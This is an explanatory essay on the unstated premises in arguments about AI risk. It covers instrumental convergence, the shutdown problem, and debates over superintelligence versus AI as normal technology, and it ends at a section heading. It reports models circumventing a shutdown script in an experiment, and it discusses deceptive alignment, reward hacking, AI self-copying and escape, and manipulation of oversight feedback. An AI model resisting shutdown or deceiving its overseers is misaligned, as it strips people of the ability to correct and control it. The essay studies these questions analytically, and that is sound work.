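# Hidden assumptions in AI alignment arguments, and what vivid pessimistic writing does to them

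## What is a hidden assumption in an argument about AI risk?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers, or humanity as a whole, intend. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes it more loosely as making sure that artificial agents "want what we want them to want". An agent here is a system that has goals for the outside world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Misalignment is the failure to make such a system pursue the right goals. The most serious worries concern superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody can safely test in advance how such an AI would behave, so arguments about superintelligence rely heavily on general claims about how goals and intelligence are related.

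The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out two such claims that come up constantly in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent values for its own sake. A brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not establish which goals a real training process would produce. Bostrom also notes that it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

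According to the instrumental convergence thesis, whatever an agent's final goal, it will usually do better if it stays in operation and has more resources and better technology. The standard example is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how the machine might, without any malice, kill people to stop them from deactivating it or turn their bodies into paperclips.

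The standard argument for catastrophe combines these claims with some others. Companies will build agents that outperform people, because such agents are worth a lot of money. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and engineers have no reliable way to give agents good goals or to check for them before release. Some of these agents will therefore have goals their makers never intended. Power helps with nearly any goal, so those agents will seek it, and because they can outthink people, they will probably get it. Humanity then permanently loses control of its future, and perhaps dies out.

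In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes reactions to this argument that range from "essentially made up and incoherent" to a belief that extinction is almost certain. She adds that most people's arguments depend on "hard-to-articulate intuitions and assumptions".

### Enthymemes and warrants

A hidden assumption is a premise that an argument needs but does not state. Logicians call an argument with a missing premise an enthymeme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* entry gives an example from 2001, when US Vice President Dick Cheney defended the decision not to treat foreign terrorism suspects as prisoners of war. Cheney argued that someone who enters the country illegally is not a lawful combatant and so does not deserve that treatment. The missing premise is that only lawful combatants deserve it. Once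 this premise is stated, a reader can ask what makes a combatant lawful, and why countries often recognize soldiers who slip across a border as prisoners of war.

Leaving out a premise is not dishonest. Hitchcock (1985) observes in *Enthymematic Arguments* that most arguments outside careful philosophy and mathematics leave one out. The same is true of arguments about AI.

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for the general rule that connects an argument's grounds to its claim. In his example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject because Harry was born in Bermuda. A listener who accepts that Harry was born there can still ask how the claim follows. The warrant is that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. It can have exceptions (Harry may have changed his nationality), and it needs its own backing, in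 this case the British Nationality Acts.

Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, argues that a warrant, the rule that carries an argument from its premises to its conclusion, is different from a missing premise. The difference matters because people who look for *the* hidden premise assume there is exactly one. Hitchcock takes the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The rule behind it might concern things no more dangerous than alcohol, things no more dangerous than anything legal, or marijuana alone. The argument is consistent with all three, so a critic does better to ask whether *any* rule that would justify the step is well established.

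Readers can also easily fill a gap in an argument with a bad premise. Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, points out that anyone can make any argument valid by adding "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion", which merely repeats the argument. The opposite mistake is to add a sweeping generalization, which is easy to refute but which the author may never have believed. A fair reconstruction falls somewhere between the two, and people will disagree about where.

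### The off switch

One argument about AI is that an AI cannot reach its goal if it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's often-repeated short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An article in Scientific American calls the machine's wish to preserve itself "a logical consequence" of this fact.

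A machine that can't reach its goal once it is shut down has a reason to resist shutdown, but that doesn't mean it will resist. The obvious missing assumption is that agents resist whatever keeps them from a goal. People break that rule every day. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a philosopher who has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The shutdown argument works only if the AI has goals that reach past the shutdown, ranks them above obedience, and is able to resist.

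Bostrom acknowledged that the argument for self-preservation needs goals that reach past the shutdown, and he starts from an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". The slogan about coffee leaves out this condition. If a system's only goal is to answer the question in front of it, turning it off afterwards doesn't interfere with that goal. Conitzer considers a machine whose primary goal is to be shut down and which does other work only if it fails at that. The reasoning behind the slogan would give this machine a reason to seek shutdown.

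Even the stated half of the argument depends on the assumption that nobody else will finish the job. Bostrom notes that software agents can copy themselves exactly, so the survival of one particular copy need not matter much to them. If another copy will fetch the coffee, the first can be switched off and the goal will still be met.

Most of the philosophical difficulty is in ranking the goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) grants for the sake of argument that AI systems maximize goals, then asks what happens if respect for human preferences is one of them. Survival may help the system achieve one goal but conflict with another, so we can't infer what it will do without a premise about what its goals are and how much weight each has. Whether the case for catastrophe needs an AI with a single goal is a separate dispute.

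A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad examines, makes this premise explicit. Thornley imagines an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. He proves that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. The proof uses six assumptions. Five are familiar from decision theory, such as the assumption that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. An agent that minded disobeying would violate that assumption, so the theorem would not apply to it. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would much rather eat it, but drops it when asked.

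Ability, the most mundane of the three conditions, requires the system to understand that a shutdown is coming and what it would mean, and to have some means of interfering. Russell's longer version includes the understanding, since it describes a machine that is "sufficiently intelligent", but such a machine could still have no way to interfere.

Experiments have begun to test these conditions. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose 2026 study Thorstad reviews, gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown and kept answering between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling the models to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when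 the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the models stopped circumventing it.

These models could resist shutdown, and whether they put finishing the task first depended a good deal on how the prompt was worded. This challenges the assumption that models will obey without extra work to make them do so. But it is weak evidence for a fixed drive to survive, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task. Thorstad adds that the tests covered one kind of task, with nothing harmful at stake, and that the models date from 2025.

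An AI that resists shutdown in many situations might still accept it when carrying on would ruin the world. Thorstad notes that many final goals would go badly in a ruined world, so an AI with those goals would have a reason to stop. To conclude that the AI would cause a catastrophe anyway, the argument has to assume that it gives no weight to human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh human welfare. The broader argument about power also needs separate support for each step, from the claim that power would help an AI, to the claim that the AI will seek power, to the claim that it will seek enough to disempower everyone.

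The reassuring reply that people can always switch off a bad system also has unstated premises. It assumes that someone will notice the problem in time and be willing to act, and that the system will not prevent the shutdown.

### Background models, definitions, values and cruxes

A hidden assumption is part of a particular argument, while a background model is the whole set of beliefs about AI and the world from which a person reasons, mostly without stating them. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that the classic case for AI risk developed around one image of advanced AI, a system that pursues a specified objective or learns by open-ended trial and error from sparse rewards. Developers instead built systems that imitate huge amounts of human writing and then shaped them with feedback. A reader with the older image in mind will assume, almost without noticing, that an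 AI has long-term goals. Someone who pictures a chatbot may just as easily assume that it doesn't.

A definition cannot be false in the way a prediction can, but it can still hide an assumption. On a common definition, an AI is misaligned if its goals are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad observes that a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea would then count as misaligned. Some future systems will very likely be misaligned in this sense, but it does not follow that they would sacrifice humanity for their goals. An argument that switches from the mild meaning of "misaligned" to the drastic one assumes the point in dispute.

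Value judgements are claims about what is good or bad, and no test of an AI system will settle them. The standard argument contains at least one. A well-known version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith states it explicitly, as the premise that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Most readers will agree, but some philosophers would not, for instance because they think humanity's successors might be wiser than we are. Shorter versions of the argument usually leave this judgement unstated, which makes it a hidden assumption too.

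A crux is a belief that would change a person's conclusion if it changed. It may be explicit. Cotra's list of disagreements between optimists and pessimists begins with whether AI models will have long-term goals at all. Optimists often expect models to behave more like tools or to act out of habit, while pessimists expect training to favor long-term goals because having them is a simple way to do well at many complex tasks. This question is a crux for someone whose fear of AI depends on the answer, whether or not they have said so, but not for someone who mainly fears what people will do with obedient machines.

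### Unstated does not mean untrue

A premise is hidden if the author left it out, whether or not it is true. Govier notes that when critics fill in missing premises, some turn out to be true, some false and some impossible to verify. Arguments about the off switch include all three kinds. In the math-problem experiment, the premise that the models were able to resist shutdown was true. The premise that the AI has a goal that extends beyond its own shutdown is false for Conitzer's machine. Whether a future superintelligence would rank its goals above obedience is undecided.

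An argument with a false premise is unsound, but its conclusion may still be true for other reasons. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which people want an AI to shut itself down, but the AI comes to treat useful steps toward shutdown as rewarding in themselves. It may then stay on indefinitely, collecting reward for approaching a shutdown it never completes. The AI would avoid shutdown even though it doesn't need to stay on to finish some other task, such as fetching coffee.

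The same caution applies to the critics' results. Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow have both objected to instrumental convergence, but Tarsney describes their objections as mainly negative. They argue that the claim that AI systems will tend to seek power is unsupported, at least in a form strong enough to matter, but they do not claim to have shown that it is false.

### The trouble with "by default"

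The phrase "by default" is especially likely to hide premises. People who say that AI will be misaligned or seek power by default are making a comparison with some baseline, often without saying which, even though the claim sounds like a forecast.

Stephen Omohundro, an early writer on AI motivation, qualified his claim fairly carefully. Bostrom quotes his definition of an AI's basic drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Companies do try to counteract them, so the definition doesn't settle what their products will do, which depends on how hard the drives are to remove.

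Tarsney uses a more exact baseline. A goal counts as convergent, roughly, if an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. The random process must not favor any outcome or rule out any pattern of preferences in advance. This is a sensible way to represent complete ignorance about what an agent wants, but training is meant to make some goals far more likely than others. The baseline therefore implies a real danger only if we also assume that developers will struggle to be confident, before release, that they have trained the tendency out. Tarsney states this assumption plainly and is unsure how hard it will be to gain that confidence.

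Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* states its baseline assumption in the title. The essay also describes the training method it assumes, in which a single powerful neural network learns many difficult tasks with the help of human feedback. Readers can therefore ask whether a given company trains its models that way and what countermeasures it takes.

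Most uses of the phrase are vaguer. "Misaligned by default" might mean that today's training methods would produce misaligned systems if nobody changed them. It might also mean that the ordinary precautions a company takes to protect its reputation would fail, or that even a serious safety effort would fail while companies race each other and governments don't intervene. These claims call for different remedies. "Alignment by default", the optimists' phrase, is ambiguous in the same way. One optimist may believe that intelligence itself leads to decent values, while another expects customers to refuse unsafe products.

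Without a baseline, the claim is also hard to test. A pessimist can say that the makers of a well-behaved new model must have taken special precautions, and an optimist can say that the makers of a badly behaved one must have been unusually careless.

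## What do the main pictures of advanced AI take for granted?

Two background models dominate arguments about advanced AI. In the pessimistic one, companies are on track to build a superintelligence, which will take control of the world if its goals are wrong. In the optimistic one, AI is a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity, which people will spend decades learning to use and will keep under control as they do. Few people hold either model in full, and many accept some of a model's assumptions but reject others.

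Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, rather than about the technology itself. That fits the dispute over how fast businesses will adopt AI, but it fits less well with the dispute over what goals an AI picks up in training, which is partly a technical question that experiments can help answer.

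### A decisive lead and a single catastrophe

The standard argument for catastrophe depends on an AI that can outthink the people trying to stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, include a step explaining how an AI could become that capable. An AI that can improve its own intelligence will use each improvement to make the next one, and may quickly surpass human intelligence, a process the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. By the time people notice that the AI isn't doing what they wanted, it is so much better than they are at planning and persuasion that they have almost no chance of regaining control.

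The grim conclusion depends heavily on the self-improvement step. Without it, people would be trying to correct a flawed machine about as capable as themselves, with help from other machines, and could probably try again if they failed. The conclusion requires a decisive lead, in which some AI gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Rapid self-improvement is one way to gain that lead, but several weaker systems might also gain it together if they shared a flaw.

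The best-known statement of the optimistic model is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They take shared flaws seriously, and recall the worms that targeted Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran the same software. But they deny that a very capable AI would automatically have a decisive lead. They prefer not to talk about intelligence, and instead distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (its ability to change the world around it). They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but think people can prevent the step from capability to power. Pessimists tend to give up on blocking that step, so they try to ensure that an all-powerful AI would be benign.

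In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) expect some agents to seek power in any large system of agents with different interests, human or artificial. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They worry that one agent or a tight coalition might succeed. They would therefore rather strengthen the institutions that monitor and punish overreach than try to remove the desire for power from every individual AI, which they suspect may be impossible. Their proposal assumes, without saying so, that no AI will have a decisive lead, since such institutions work when the players are evenly enough matched to restrain each other.

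Pessimists also tend to assume that catastrophe will come as one event. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or ruins humanity's future for good) as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh finds three assumptions behind the hypothesis. The first is that one superintelligence causes all the trouble. The second is that it is connected to so much of the world's infrastructure that the damage can spread everywhere. The third is that nothing limits its growth, whereas in nature a growing population of predators eventually runs short of prey.

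Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many AI systems each do limited damage, which adds up until society is too fragile to survive a shock. This requires neither a superintelligence nor an AI that seeks power. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, propaganda tailored to each person has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into homes through smart refrigerators, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people don't know which reports to believe, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

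Which hypothesis is right affects what governments should do. If disaster would come from one runaway system, it makes sense to watch the few organizations capable of building it, and Kasirzadeh compares the necessary controls to those on nuclear weapons. If disaster would build up from many sources, regulators in different sectors need to share information, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. Kasirzadeh recommends both.

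The accumulative hypothesis also has debatable premises. Harms must compound faster than people can repair them, and the collapse must be permanent. To the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, a regional outbreak that disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but economies and supply chains recovered, so it is poor evidence that the world can't. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the hypothesis still needs validating, for example with simulations, and that nobody yet knows which warning signs would show that a threshold is near.

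So someone can reject the single-event picture without being an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor like Kasirzadeh's distinction and want more attention given to slow, systemic harms, such as inequality and the decline of the free press. But they doubt that these harms would amount to an existential catastrophe.

### Goals nobody intended

Pessimists often use the story of King Midas to illustrate how hard it is to tell an AI exactly what we want. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly what he asked for, and then found that he couldn't eat. An AI might instead pick up a goal that its trainers never specified. Either mistake would support the pessimist's argument, but a precaution against one may not prevent the other.

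Narayanan and Kapoor have a sensible answer to the Midas problem. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Companies give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a machine with no common sense would fail long before it could do serious harm.

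This answer assumes that a system with bad goals will behave badly while the stakes are still low. An AI that understood its situation might instead behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, which is called deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and add further defenses outside the model. These measures help, but they are enough only if detection keeps pace with deception. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to, while conceding that how useful it is to look inside a model depends on how developers build it and how much they invest in the tools.

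Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with the pessimists that rewarding a system for maximizing a single objective over a long period is notorious for going wrong. A boat-racing program trained to score points learned to circle the same few targets instead of finishing the race. They guess that in the real world such systems would be useless more often than dangerous.

Almost everyone in this debate accepts the mild form of the assumption. Leibo and colleagues, who reject much of the thinking behind alignment research, say that there will always be a gap between what people want and any simplified objective they can give a machine. They take some misalignment as given and ask how society can stay stable despite it. People still disagree about how large the gap will be in a very capable system and whether anyone will notice it in time.

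### Do human values have to agree?

Anyone who plans to give a superintelligence the right values has to decide which values those are. Leibo and colleagues think that much alignment work relies on an often unstated premise they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs and values. Their main example is a 2004 proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence should aim for what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up closer together. On this approach, today's moral disagreements are mostly errors that further thought would remove.

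Leibo and colleagues compare the convergence axiom to an axiom in geometry. For a flat surface, mathematicians assume that parallel lines never meet, but they can replace that assumption with another and get an equally consistent geometry for a sphere. Leibo and colleagues propose to drop the convergence axiom in the same way and see what kind of AI safety results. They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a huge patchwork quilt. People don't need to share the same values to live together. Drivers with different destinations and abilities share the roads because they follow the same traffic laws. Legislators who disagree about almost everything can still pass a budget, and people often obey a court ruling they think is wrong because they accept the court's authority.

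An AI built on this model would need to behave appropriately for its setting. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an assistant that helps comedians but unacceptable from one that handles tech support. Different communities would shape the rules for the systems they use, and overlapping authorities, from app developers to regulators, would share control.

Leibo and colleagues cite disagreements that survive education, better information and time to think as evidence against convergence. Such disagreements are common, but they don't count heavily against the axiom, because it describes ideal conditions that nobody has ever been in. Nothing we can observe counts much in its favor either, which is a strong reason not to base a safety plan on it.

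The case for catastrophe, however, doesn't depend on this axiom, because an AI could kill everyone whether or not people could ever have agreed about ethics. The axiom supports a particular remedy, in which a single AI with the correct values runs things on everyone's behalf. A pessimist who gave up the axiom might become more worried, because no set of values for that AI would be acceptable to everyone.

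Leibo and colleagues would say that even preventing extinction is less neutral than it sounds. Anyone planning how to do it has to decide which sacrifices are acceptable and who makes them, and some cultures put sacred values above survival. That is a good point about how hard it will be to organize prevention, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

They also raise the most serious difficulty for their own approach, which is that a powerful AI might manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to keep its behavior appropriate. They propose designing decentralized feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it. They assume people could do this even against a system more capable than its designers.

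### AI as a tool under human control

The central assumption of the optimistic model is that AI will remain a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor use the statement that AI is normal technology to describe AI today, to predict the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat AI. Combining the three can be confusing. For example, if companies started handing over control to machines, that would count against the prediction but not the recommendation, which might then become more urgent.

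The prediction rests partly on there being many ways to control a machine. Engineers can audit a system before releasing it, monitor it in use, give it access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. These are alternatives to having a person approve every decision, which would cancel out most of the benefit of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to use such controls mainly out of self-interest, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. They also expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

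Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that markets will reward control comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license after safety problems and fell behind. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Their counterexample is social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more compelling and neither customers nor regulators did much to make them safer. They attribute the difference to how easily people can assign blame. When a car crashes, everyone knows whose car it was, but researchers still disagree about whether recommendation algorithms cause the harms that people attribute to them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be like cars and others to be like social media, so the assumption that markets will reward control holds for only some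 uses. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

This rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. If that's right, much of the fear of superintelligence is confused. But the claim assumes that at least some AI systems are trustworthy, which is part of what the pessimists dispute. Someone whose AI assistants are misaligned may be no better off than someone without any, and could be worse off.

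To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions that could turn out wrong. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that much of what happens is random and that good human forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone could predict. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, and they object that subjects in existing tests of persuasion have too little at stake. In one test, the most a subject could lose was a £20 bonus, which would go to charity. An AI that regularly talked people into ruinous decisions would be a serious problem for the optimistic model.

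*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. It says that superintelligence is a meaningful concept and is possible, and that control without alignment is not enough to keep people safe.

### Will institutions have time to adapt?

The optimists also assume that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of a new AI method, the development of products that use it, and the adoption of those products by individuals and organizations. A laboratory breakthrough can happen quickly, but hospitals and law firms take much longer to reorganize their work around it.

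In earlier research, Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and safety is a major reason. The healthcare software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The tool partly based its predictions on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

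Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, economists found little sign of it in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganized their workers around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a typical day.

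Those numbers describe 2024 and 2025, and a claim about speed needs newer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate of new applications a key thing to track, but they and their opponents disagree even about the present. According to the guide, enthusiasts cite how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users, but those early users were mostly curious people trying a free app. As more data arrives, each side seems to become more confident in its own reading.

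The more basic objection is to the comparison with electricity. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies, since its later effects could still be very abnormal. The AI Futures Project goes further and denies that advanced AI will spread slowly.

The optimistic model allows for fast technical progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology, but they expect the speed of its effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on capabilities. Their chart places people by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles. Many chief executives of AI companies are high on potential and low on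 obstacles, as when they predict a century of progress in a few years. Kapoor and colleagues want to be high on both. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this would lead to superintelligence.

So a faster or more capable model is not, by itself, evidence against them. The 2025 guide also says that being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 is no reason to agree with the thesis. A footnote concedes that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

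Narayanan and Kapoor also rely heavily on the assumption that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, not its development. This is obviously true of unemployment, since no AI can take a job in a company that doesn't use it. It is much less clear for loss of control. If an AI did something disastrous while only its developers were using it, or copied itself onto other computers, slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't help. Narayanan and Kapoor do discuss an AI that escapes, and they rely on strong cybersecurity and well-protected infrastructure to contain it. That may work, but it is a claim about defenses, and the history of electricity is not evidence for it. In their guide, they explain that their economic case depends on obstacles to adoption, while their safety case depends mainly on the claim that people can control AI without solving alignment, so a reader can accept one case and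 reject the other.

### Chances to intervene

Even someone who believes in superintelligence may think that people would have plenty of opportunities to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and would therefore want to keep them alive, at least until machines ran the entire economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. (He has since called AI an existential risk himself, though mainly because of what people might do with it.)

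Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. For a catastrophe to happen, people would have to build the AI, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let the AI get terrible weapons and fail to switch it off. They could intervene at each of these points, so they can prevent the disaster.

Most of these opportunities arise only once the superintelligence exists, and Swoboda and colleagues offer little support for them beyond its definition. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at nearly everything that involves thinking, so the argument is that it could earn money on the financial markets, hack into weapons facilities, hide copies of itself around the world, and make itself so essential to power grids that turning it off would cause chaos. This is a fair reply to someone who accepts the definition,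 but it is not independent evidence that a superintelligence can exist, or that intelligence would be enough to do all this with restricted access and limited time. It would not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

Swoboda and colleagues find the earliest opportunity, the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, more promising. It depends on two implicit assumptions, that people would recognize a dangerous AI before they finished it and that they would cooperate to stop it. The first is doubtful because models have developed abilities that their makers did not predict, and attempts to explain what is happening inside them sometimes produce plausible but wrong answers. The second is doubtful because no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause in training the most powerful systems that the Future of Life Institute, which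 employs one of the paper's authors, called for in 2023. This is evidence of strong competitive pressure, but laboratories and governments might act differently after a frightening accident, when the reasons for stopping would be much harder to dismiss.

The argument also moves quickly from having opportunities to being able to use them. A long series of opportunities is reassuring if people's chances of taking each one are fairly independent, but less so if the same rivalry between companies or the same blind spot would cause people to miss them all.

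According to the related Argument from Human Frailty, AI can cause a catastrophe only if people design, use or regulate it badly, through familiar failings such as carelessness, greed and overconfidence. We already have good reasons to correct those failings, the argument goes, so there's little need to spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues point out that a disaster might arise from many researchers' separate work, with no one person obviously at fault. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But if every disaster involving technology counts as human failure, the premise is trivially true and gives no guidance. To make it useful, defenders would have to say which failings matter most, and finding that out may require studying the scenarios they want to neglect.

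### Who has to prove their case?

Each of these assumptions supports a particular conclusion, and evidence could count against each of them, though it would rarely be conclusive.

| Assumption | Conclusion that needs it | Who denies or doubts it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, or several that fail together, gains a decisive lead | People could not correct a bad AI | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI greatly speeds up AI research, but rival systems stay close together and keep each other in check |
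| Catastrophe comes as one event | Watching the few most advanced developers is the main defense | Kasirzadeh | Harms from ordinary AI systems feed one another and leave societies steadily weaker |
| Training produces dangerous unintended goals | A very capable AI would act against people | Narayanan and Kapoor | Capable systems behave well even with real power and no sign of supervision |
| Human values converge | A single AI with the right values could act for everyone | Leibo and colleagues | Informed people with plenty of time to talk still disagree |
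| AI remains a tool | Control does not require solving alignment | AI Futures Project | AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting, or often persuades people to harm themselves |
| Adoption is slow | Institutions can adapt in time | AI Futures Project | Hospitals, banks and utilities hand major decisions to new models within a year or two |
| People will have chances to intervene | People can stop a dangerous AI | Swoboda and colleagues | Developers miss clear warning signs, or see them and carry on |

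Good behavior by today's models is consistent with both the optimistic picture and the fear that a more capable system would behave well only until it had a good opportunity to do otherwise, so a pessimist can always ask for a harder test. The difficulty for optimists is that some of the observations that would refute their picture might come too late to be of much use.

When evidence leaves a question open, much depends on which answer people treat as the default, and each side uses its own. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032,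 before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different, because we can't find out by measurement whether one is coming.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show which side has to prove its case. Research could also reveal that the danger from misalignment is real. It is just as unproven that people will keep control of far more capable systems, so by the same standard we could call that speculative safety. Astronomers did not treat their uncertainty about the asteroid as a reason to stop watching it. The AI Futures Project objects to labeling some risks speculative and then giving them low priority.

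Pessimists also shift the burden of proof. Swoboda and colleagues note that if superintelligence poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. On that view, any serious doubt is a reason for caution, and those who want to build superintelligence must show that it's safe. But the claim that there is only one chance follows from assuming the decisive lead and the single catastrophe, which optimists have not accepted.

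In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. The *AI 2027* team keeps asking them to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, and considers their refusal a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such detailed scenarios make sense only to someone who already shares that team's worldview.

The choice of default also depends on a value judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI. They think many opponents of a California AI safety bill in 2024 objected on these grounds, because its justification did not convince people who did not share its unstated premises. Someone who thinks extinction would be incomparably worse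 than a delay in new technology will place the burden on developers instead.

Critics also make the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, gives technology executives too much say over policy, and draws attention away from the harm that AI is already doing. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of these effects. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor vetoed the state's bill on catastrophic risks while signing several on current problems such as deepfakes. The argument depends on attention to one danger reducing attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this may happen sometimes, but it is not a general rule. Even if it were, that would only be a reason to talk about extinction less and would not show that extinction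 is unlikely.

Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government among the policies that make sense on either view. The merits of other policies depend on which view is right. Letting anyone download powerful AI models would help prevent a few companies from dominating the technology, which is one of the main dangers if AI is a normal technology. But if a superintelligence is coming, it would also make that superintelligence harder to control.

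## Which working assumptions of science and engineering may fail for alignment?

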